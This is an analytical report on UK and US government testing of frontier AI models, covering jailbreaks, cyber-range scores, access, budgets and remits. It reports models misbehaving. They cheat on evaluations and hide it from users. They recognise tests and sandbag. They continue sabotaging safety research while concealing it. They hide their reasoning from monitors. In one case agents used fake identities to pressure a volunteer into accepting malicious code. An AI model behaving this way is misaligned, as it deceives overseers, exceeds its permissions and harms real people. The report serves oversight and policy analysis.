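OpenAI worked on fixes for the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

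Better access probably doesn't explain much of the institute's success. Both the institute and the private teams could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see at once how the filters had labelled each attempt. OpenAI also gave the institute the exact wording of its policies, but doesn't say whether the private teams got this. The institute's staff may simply be very good at breaking safeguards. But OpenAI scored its own jailbreaks on a set of hacking tasks and doesn't give a score for the institute's, so it's unclear how much more dangerous the institute's were.

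The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public summary of its two years of testing, in December 2025. By then it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Safeguards were improving, though. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

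If every model fails testing, one model's failure is little help in judging whether it's safe enough to release. The time an expert needs to find a flaw is more informative, since far fewer amateurs will find a flaw that takes an expert seven hours than one that takes ten minutes. Even this measure may make a model look safer than it is if the testers are tired or inexperienced.

### Flaws credited to each government

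In July 2026 Transformer wrote that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. It took this as a sign that the British testers were doing better work.

OpenAI's card fits the description. Its sections on cyber tests and safeguards credit the UK institute with several rounds of jailbreaks and don't credit the US center with any. For Anthropic's card, the claim relies on Transformer's reading.

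But a missing credit is weak evidence that the US center found nothing. Its testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI described in a separate post. They also tested GPT-5.5 before release, using both a launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. The GPT-5.5 card includes the center's findings on the model's cyber abilities, but credits the work on cyber safeguards to the UK institute and other outside testers. The two governments may have partly divided the work. If so, counting safeguard flaws would make the British testers look better regardless of how good the American testing was.

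The center may also have been less free to be quoted. Transformer reports that in June, a month before the GPT-5.6 card came out, the administration stopped the center from publishing model assessments. The order may not have covered what a developer could say, but it could have made officials cautious about appearing in a company's document.

### Tests of hacking ability

Government testers have found fewer surprises when measuring what models can do. The UK institute's work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, shows what they can add to a company's own testing.

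AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

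The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it a way in. It couldn't say whether the model could beat good defences, because nobody was defending the simulated network and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment. A month later, a newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). A government's assessment of a model can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

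The institute's forecasts have also become outdated quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend. Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) reports that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range the institute had built. Public testers, like companies, have trouble keeping their tests hard enough.

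OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models) allow a closer comparison, because they report results from several testers, including Irregular, a private security company.

| Tester | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Passed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks; built no complete working attack on well-defended software | Solved 96.7% of a harder set of capture-the-flag tasks; built no complete working attack on well-defended software |
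| Irregular | Solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, with a 26% average success rate | Solved 7 of 11, with a 28% average success rate |
| UK institute | Completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts | Completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts |
| US center | Beat earlier GPT models on two sets of tasks; experts saw a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex | No cyber result in the card |

OpenAI rated both models "High" for cyber risk, below its top level, "Critical", which requires the ability to attack well-defended targets. Nothing the governments found contradicts that rating. The UK institute's simulated network was weakly defended, so a model could complete the attack on it and still fall short of "Critical".

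The testers disagree more about how much the newer model improved. Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, while the UK institute's results suggest a big jump. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular alone, it might have thought the new model was barely more dangerous than the old one. But the institute's results come from only ten attempts per model. If the models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 2 successes against 7 would still appear by chance about 7% of the time.

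Scores for the same model also shift between reports. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts according to OpenAI's April card, and in 2 of 10 according to its July card. This small change is a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points.

Other developers now regularly include results from the UK's cyber ranges in their evidence. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five cyber evaluations alongside the institute's range tests, and places the model between Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Such a test can be useful even if it finds nothing the developer missed, because it checks a judgment that would otherwise rest on tasks the company chose.

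### Cheating and attacks on real people

Testers have also found models misbehaving without being asked to. A July 2026 study by the UK institute found models cheating in every one of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

Government, private and in-house testers broadly agreed about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the model tried to cheat in 12% of the UK institute's samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15%. METR detected so much cheating that it no longer considered its measurement of the model's abilities reliable. In OpenAI's internal experiments, the model also showed more of certain kinds of misbehavior than GPT-5.5, and the company attributed the increase mostly to the new model's greater persistence.

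The UK institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. In some cases, the model appeared to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. In its private reasoning, it often described its methods as cheating, but it then played them down or left them out in its reports to the user. A company that read only those reports would miss much of this.

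AISI made its most striking discovery by accident. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models and two cyber ranges. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

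In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's volunteers to approve the code. A human reviewer caught and rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

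The incident partly supports the case for public testing, because the institute found serious behavior and published it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported similar incidents, so the companies were aware of this kind of risk. The institute's mistakes also contributed to the behavior. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, although in others the agent misbehaved even with the right instructions. The behavior began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

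The AI Security Institute has since based a test on the accident. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A company could now run a similar simulation before release, which may be more valuable than the original finding.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US center's most detailed public work compares Chinese models with American ones. In that work, the center has clearly corrected a developer's account of how good its own model is, though not of how dangerous it is.

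The center released its first big comparison in September 2025. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes a test of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better in nearly every category, especially software engineering and cybersecurity. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says the DeepSeek models also lagged on cost, security and adoption.

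CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, in November 2025. The model solved 40% of one set of hacking tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On a mathematics contest, Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5, 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI also found that the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

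The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, explains the method best. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of which weren't public. It combined the scores with a technique developed for school exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

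A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The center rescaled abilities so that every extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek reported that V4 matched American models released about two months earlier. The center found that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. V4 scored 90% on a well-known public science test, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 91%. On the center's hacking tasks, it scored 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't look at the results and then pick the ones that favored American models.

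In July 2026 the two governments published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a week after Moonshot released the model, so the order against publishing evidently had exceptions. The testers gave Kimi K3 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never took full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. But it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The assessment came out a few days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. Once people can download a model, its developer can't reliably recall it or force users to keep its safeguards.

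These comparisons have several weaknesses:

- The center gave each model little computing effort. It capped hacking attempts on DeepSeek V4 at a million "weighted" tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the UK institute allows up to 50 million tokens on its harder tasks. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Every model had the same limit, so the ranking may still be right, but a slow and thorough model would suffer.
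- The size of the gap depends on the subject. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open Chinese model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, which is a smaller gap than eight months. The UK figure covers cyber alone and the American one covers five fields, so both could be correct.
- The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark, and its margin of error was wider as a result.
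- The test of Communist Party talking points had no counterpart for American officials' talking points, so it can't show whether American models have a similar bias towards their own government.

The evaluations also pose a political problem because the department that runs them promotes American business and is grading its foreign rivals. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes Lutnick praising the 2025 report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But the center has published some results that favored Chinese models, which suggests its evaluations aren't simply propaganda. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%. Releasing the unpublished tests to a neutral laboratory would do more to settle doubts about fairness.

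### Counting what nobody found

These cases show that government testers sometimes find things companies miss, but not how often this happens or whether a government team does better than another equally skilled team.

A developer writing its own system card can leave out an embarrassing flaw or, to show how careful it is, mention one it has already fixed. It can also choose whether to say who found a flaw. In the card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic says that during external testing "a partner" saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated this low in severity, and an outsider would need the partner's own account to judge that rating.

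Most government findings are unpublished too. The US center had published only a handful of the 40-odd evaluations that NIST had counted by May 2026. The AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that it had shared its results mostly within government and with companies. If either team's best discoveries were serious enough to keep secret, the public record understates that team's usefulness.

The order of testing also distorts the count. A company usually fixes the flaws it finds before handing over a model, so outsiders never see them and can't confirm that the company found them. Government testers then search a model whose easy problems have already been fixed. A short list of findings could mean that they tested poorly or that the company tested well.

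A method that wildlife biologists use to count the fish in a lake could help estimate how many flaws both company and government testers have missed. The biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of a second catch have marks. Suppose a company finds 20 flaws in a model's safeguards and a government team, searching the same version separately, finds 10, including 5 that the company also found. Because the government team found a quarter of the company's 20 flaws, it probably found about a quarter of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 40. The two teams found 25 between them, leaving about 15 that nobody has found.

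The estimate would be too low if some flaws were much easier to find than others, since both teams would tend to find the easy ones. Even so, it would be more informative than any current system card. The two teams would have to work independently on the same version, with similar access and time, and then compare their lists. Adding a second in-house team would show whether a government tester finds flaws that another company team would miss. No developer or government has published such a comparison.

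### Too little effort

Government and company testers can also both miss the same thing. One common reason is poor elicitation.

Computing limits are the easiest example to measure. The UK institute gave agents up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its cyber ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. GPT-5.5 also kept improving up to the limits in the institute's tests, so both scores are lower bounds. A well-funded attacker who spent more might get further. If a developer stopped its own tests at a similar limit, agreement between its results and the government's would provide little reassurance.

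A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that the test is meant to measure. Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower test after getting stuck in the ordinary computer network, before it reached the industrial equipment. AISI warned that the failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, but a minister who saw only the score could easily have concluded that it was.

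When a model cheats on a task, testers may overstate its skill by counting the task as a success, or understate what it could do honestly by counting it as a failure. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that scoring rules now affect some results so much that the scores mean little by themselves.

### Models that recognise a test

The other common problem is that a model may behave well because it has detected that it's in a test. This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave, since a model that would lie or cheat in ordinary use might not do so when it detects a test.

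Apollo Research, a private group, checks models' written reasoning for signs that they recognise they are being tested. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, Apollo reports that the model showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. On one test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the share was 52%, and in some samples the model correctly named the kind of test.

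The trend then seemed to reverse. In the GPT-5.6 card, Apollo reports that 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples showed signs that the model recognized it was being tested, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo couldn't tell whether the model noticed tests less often or noticed them just as often without writing it down. Apollo also found that GPT-5.6 Sol completely misidentified one test's purpose in about 70% of samples, so a model can change its behavior to suit a different test from the one it is being given.

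The UK institute faces the same doubts. It found no confirmed case of GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In a harder version of the test, it started the model partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, and the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases. In 76% of those, the model's reasoning mentioned the sabotage but the model hid it from the user. The model showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of samples in the first version and 9% in the harder one, so the institute advised caution about assuming that the low sabotage rates would hold in real use. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes the same concern about the institute's tests of four Claude models.

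Hiding a test from an agent is difficult. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had put an agent in a closed-off test environment and tried to remove identifying clues. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. In the July incident, the institute couldn't establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was fictional. If the agent did think it was fictional, its deception is less alarming as a sign of its intentions, but it was still deceiving a real volunteer.

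Companies can test models on requests from real users instead of ones that testers invented, a promising remedy that governments mostly lack. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write the final reply. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, its estimates of how often the model broke content rules were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the true rates, with bigger errors for rarer kinds of violation. A government tester would need the developer to share its users' conversations or run the test on the government's behalf.

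## Whether public testers can get enough access, money and staff

A public tester relies on developers for the models and on politicians for the money and staff to test them. The UK institute has a large budget but can't count on getting new models. The US center has testing agreements with five developers but very little money.

### Levels of access

At a minimum, a tester can send a model prompts and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. With white-box access, a tester can examine and change everything inside the model, including its weights, activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt) and gradients (measures of how a small change to the weights or the prompt would change the answer). Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access gives a tester information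 about how the company built and tested the model.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides these levels more finely. The table draws on both schemes.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Only the public version, after release | What customers can get the model to do, but not what its filters hide |
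| Early queries (black-box) | That a danger exists, if one turns up; finding none is weak evidence |
| Early queries to a reduced-safeguard model, with its written reasoning | Whether a failure came from inability or refusal |
| Word probabilities, filter decisions and some extra training (grey-box) | How likely rare answers are, and a better upper limit on ability |
| Weights, activations and gradients (white-box) | Whether the model has abilities or flaws that prompts don't reveal |
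| Training data and in-house results (outside-the-box) | Whether the company's claims hold up, and what caused a fault |

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 times someone asks for them. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing them, yet 100,000 such requests from customers would produce them about ten times. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each word can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear.

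A little extra training can bring out knowledge that a model has learned to withhold. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same, so a tester who can't retrain the model may underestimate what a thief would gain.

A model's written reasoning helps testers tell whether it can't do a task or is deliberately underperforming, but that reasoning may be becoming less useful. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for whoever is monitoring them. If so, testers will need to examine activations, which outsiders rarely see.

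*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit because it works on any kind of system, reveals few secrets, and measures what the product actually does. The paper also argues that the results will match how the system behaves in practice, which is too optimistic for models that can recognise a test and may behave differently during one.

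Developers reasonably object to giving testers more access, because a tester who sees word probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and one who works with several companies might carry knowledge between them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting testers run any analysis they like on a system that prevents them from copying the weights. This would remove much of the risk of theft but would still take up the developer's staff time.

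Public testers currently get access somewhere between black-box and grey-box. The US center often gets models with reduced safeguards, and the UK institute could see how OpenAI's filters labelled each attempt to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. American testers can examine some Chinese models more thoroughly than American ones, because anyone can download the Chinese models' weights.

### The agreements of May 2026

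On 5 May 2026 the US center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said they cover testing before and after release, joint research, and testing in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024. NIST said it had renegotiated these to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan, and a spokesperson said they are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

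NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing time and doesn't commit developers to hand over every major model. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards, so presumably they sometimes don't. It also gave no breakdown of the center's 40-odd evaluations, so readers can't tell how many were thorough.

Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements, without explanation. Transformer reported afterwards that the center was still testing frontier models, so the removal doesn't mean the agreements ended, but it made their terms harder to check.

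Even less is public about the separate testing program the White House set up under Executive Order 14409. The NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta. The administration has also declined to give key documents about the program to a nonprofit that sued for them, despite an agreement they reached in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

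### Access by invitation

When access is voluntary, a tester knows it might lose access to the next model if its report is harsh. There is no public evidence that either government has softened a finding for this reason. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI published that finding. But a tester could also give in to the pressure by choosing easier tests or working less hard on them, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

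The UK institute's access also depends on the American government. In September 2026, the White House asked for American testers to go first on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. According to Kelly, citing Politico, a senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". The request was only for a delay, but a delay that lasts until release has much the same effect on pre-deployment testing as a ban.

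In response, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, asked companies on 30 November to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), an offer they can decline.

The EU can insist on access, but it started with few staff to use it. Its code of practice also requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues think that black-box access would meet the code's lowest standard, "best practice", and that its most demanding standard would require white-box access.

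Publishing the terms of access would be a cheap improvement. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. If every system card stated what access government testers received and for how long, a developer that cut it back would at least have to disclose the change.

### Budgets and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million.

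ABC News says the center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer, which includes the loan in the center's funding, reports that the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The institute also has more than three times as many staff as the center. IFP calculates that the center would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does.

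The gap is likely to grow. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or about $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury didn't say how many years the money would cover, but even if it were spread over five, the increase alone would be about $32 million a year, three times what Congress gave the US center for 2026.

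By IFP's cost estimates, the American budget would pay for about 22 people at $10 million and about 33 at $15 million. IFP assumes that each staff member costs about $350,000 a year including benefits and support, adds 10% for overheads, and then adds 10% of that total for contractors and 8% for computing. The true number could be higher, because IFP applies one high salary to everyone, including administrators. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, which could affect about a tenth of a staff this small.

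The same assumptions would leave a $15 million center about $1 million a year for computing. At $2 per chip-hour, OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 alone would have cost at least $1.4 million. The center may not have to pay for all its computing, since a developer can let testers run a model on its servers, but this would make the center more dependent on the developer.

### A rough cost per evaluation

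The center published its first test of a frontier model in November 2024, about 18 months before NIST announced a total of more than 40 evaluations. At $10 million a year, the center would have received about $15 million over that time, or up to $25 million with the whole loan. That is roughly $375,000 to $625,000 per evaluation, assuming 40 evaluations.

This is only a rough average. It includes the center's spending on standards and research, which raises it, but leaves out staff and computing that developers and other agencies contribute outside the center's budget, which lowers it. It also combines work of very different sizes, from running a few standard tests on a model anyone can download to spending weeks attacking an unreleased one.

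Each additional evaluation would probably cost less than the average, because much of the money goes into building the tests. IFP expects a test to last many years before it needs a major update, so the center could later move its engineers from building tests to running them. That lifespan looks optimistic for cyber tests, given how quickly new models have beaten the UK institute's. If a tester has to keep replacing its tests, it can't spread the cost of building each one over as many models.

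The same calculation gives a much higher figure for the UK institute. If it had spent $80 million a year for two years, the 30 or so models it had tested by December 2025 would have cost about $5 million each. The institute also funds a lot of research, tests some models repeatedly, and probably had a smaller budget in its early days, so the higher figure doesn't show that it is wasteful.

### Proposals for more money

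A House bill would authorise $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call, he said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. Transformer blames a House rule that kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

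| Budget or proposal for the US center | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 appropriation and loan | About $15 million |
| House bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's "limited" center | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's "equipped" center | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

The House bill would therefore authorise less than President Trump asked for, and less than IFP thinks even a limited center needs. A limited center could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The equipped version would test more widely and more often, and work closely with intelligence agencies on foreign AI. IFP says officials prepared the president's request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, so it doesn't reflect how alarmed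 the government has since become.

The administration could also find money without a new law. NIST has about $1.1 billion a year for its core research, and IFP estimates that NIST can move roughly 70% of that between projects. Other agencies have an interest in the test results and could pay the center to test models for them, which would spread the cost across the government.

IFP also supports a riskier idea, creating a NIST foundation that could accept money from philanthropies and industry. IFP wants appropriations to pay for the core work, but a center that relied on AI companies for fellowships and joint projects would have another reason not to upset them. Britain already faces a version of this problem because OpenAI and Anthropic are giving its new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from the institute, but both answer to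 a government that now has more to lose from a quarrel with either company.

### Pay and borrowed expertise

IFP bases its estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It thinks senior researchers would need higher pay, which the government can offer through special hiring rules. The House bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that too.

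Some good researchers have joined the center despite the low pay. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, is its head of AI safety, and Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. People who take a pay cut to work there presumably want to influence what happens, so ignoring their findings could hurt recruitment as much as the salaries do. Making the center permanent in law might help recruitment, since candidates would have less reason to fear that the next administration will abolish it.

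The center can also borrow experts from other departments. IFP expects it to develop weapons-related tests of AI models with departments such as Energy and Homeland Security. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have nuclear scientists, secure buildings and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving the center from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, partly because Commerce's job of promoting business could conflict with safety testing.

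The Energy Department's laboratories would help most with tests that need classified information or a lot of computing. They would help less with the routine work of drawing out a new model's abilities, which requires people who work with such models constantly. A developer can also refuse the Energy Department access as easily as it can refuse the Commerce Department.

### What fits into 30 days

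Charnock and colleagues say that outside testers given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious flaws. They can run existing tests, but rarely have time to build new ones for the model or to repeat tests that went wrong. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. The American order's 30 days are nearly the same, at about 21 business days.

Testers have often had far less than 30 days. The UK institute and Apollo Research each got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. A full 30 days would be a big improvement, though the slowest tests might not fit. But the order allows "up to" 30 days, so a developer can offer fewer.

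More time also has a drawback. The developer may keep changing the model during testing, so testers could spend a month on a version that differs a lot from the one customers get. A sensible compromise is to start early on a rough version and save a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

Thirty days is also less useful to a tester with too few people. If five developers each released four models a year and each model took 30 days to test, the center would be testing one or two models at a time, on average. Thirty people might manage that, but releases bunch together, as they did on 22 September. If three models arrived at once, there would be about ten people for each, including managers and support staff.

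### Models that never come out

Pre-deployment testing is meant for models that companies plan to deploy. In November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The report drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Staff were reportedly arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

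Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from the model itself. Unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face hack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins during training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

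Companies also use these models to build the next ones. In a letter that Burnham made public on 30 November, the UK institute warned that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

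The 30-day period in the American order is counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, so it never begins for a model that the developer doesn't share. The US center's agreements are more flexible, and NIST says it has tested some models that remained unreleased. No public information shows whether these included the companies' strongest models.

Internal models could be easier to test well, because without a launch date, testers could take months. But the company would have less to gain from giving testers access, since no customers are waiting for the results. It could also finish the model's successor before the testing was done. It would be better to start testing when a company's staff begin using a model for their own work, and to test again as the model changes. Testers would then need some access to the company's logs as well as the model, because much of the danger would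 come from what the model does inside the company. METR's examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring shows that outsiders can do this kind of work when a company cooperates.

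## What the national-security framing leaves out and keeps secret

Even a tester with good access and plenty of money can miss a danger outside its remit. If it keeps its results secret, few people can use them or notice its mistakes. Britain and the United States have both narrowed their testers' remits, and the United States has stopped publishing most of its test results.

### What the testers dropped

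Both bodies started with broad remits. Sunak promised in 2023 that Britain's institute would examine everything from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the most extreme risks. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding paper, also set out plans to test psychological effects on users and models' ability to escape human control. In the United States, unclassified tests under Biden's 2024 memorandum were to cover privacy and discrimination where appropriate. NIST, the American institute's parent agency, says it launched ARIA, a program for testing how AI affects people and society, in May 2024.

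The table compares what happened to these subjects with how they are treated in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers risks that companies must assess, not necessarily those the EU AI Office will test.

| Subject | UK institute | US center | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Kept | Kept | Named |
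| Loss of human control | Kept | In the 2024 memorandum, but not named in 2025 | Named |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Founding subject; still studies persuasion | Only in foreign models | Named, as harmful manipulation |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Dropped | Not named, but a general duty may cover it |
| Psychological harm to users | Founding subject; some research continues | Not named | Not named, but a general duty may cover it |
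| Fraud and child abuse images | Added | Not named | Not named |
| Foreign rivals' models | Not a stated priority, but tests some | Added | Covers any developer selling in the EU |

The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This list is closer to the American one than one might expect, and it also omits bias. But signatories must also look for large-scale risks beyond these four, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

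The British institute's research is broader than its new name suggests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* included a survey in which a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Its researchers have also run large experiments on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. Neither subject is obviously about security, so the renaming seems to have narrowed the institute's research less than critics feared, apart from its work on bias.

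American practice follows the narrower remit more closely. When Scale AI asked which area of national security to start with, the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update*, a March 2026 presentation, lists other tasks the White House has given the agency. One is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Another is to research how closely Chinese models' output matches Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, publish the results.

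A hostile state could use a popular chatbot to influence Americans, which is a security argument for measuring political slant only in Chinese models. But an American company could do the same, either on its own or under pressure from an American official.

The center's remit could also change again quickly. Transformer points out that its current responsibilities aren't set out in law, so the next commerce secretary could restore the old subjects or drop more without asking Congress.

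### A chatbot and a thirteen-year-old

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) mentions, among related stories, a lawsuit in which parents allege that Google's Gemini coached a 13-year-old in North Carolina on hiding self-harm and planning her own funeral. She allegedly used Gemini on a laptop from her school. Nobody has proved the claims in court.

Neither the American nor the British remit would lead a tester to look for this behavior, because one child in danger isn't a threat to the state. But a small failure rate can hurt many people. If a chatbot has a million conversations a year with suicidal teenagers and handles one in a thousand badly, that's a thousand dangerous conversations a year.

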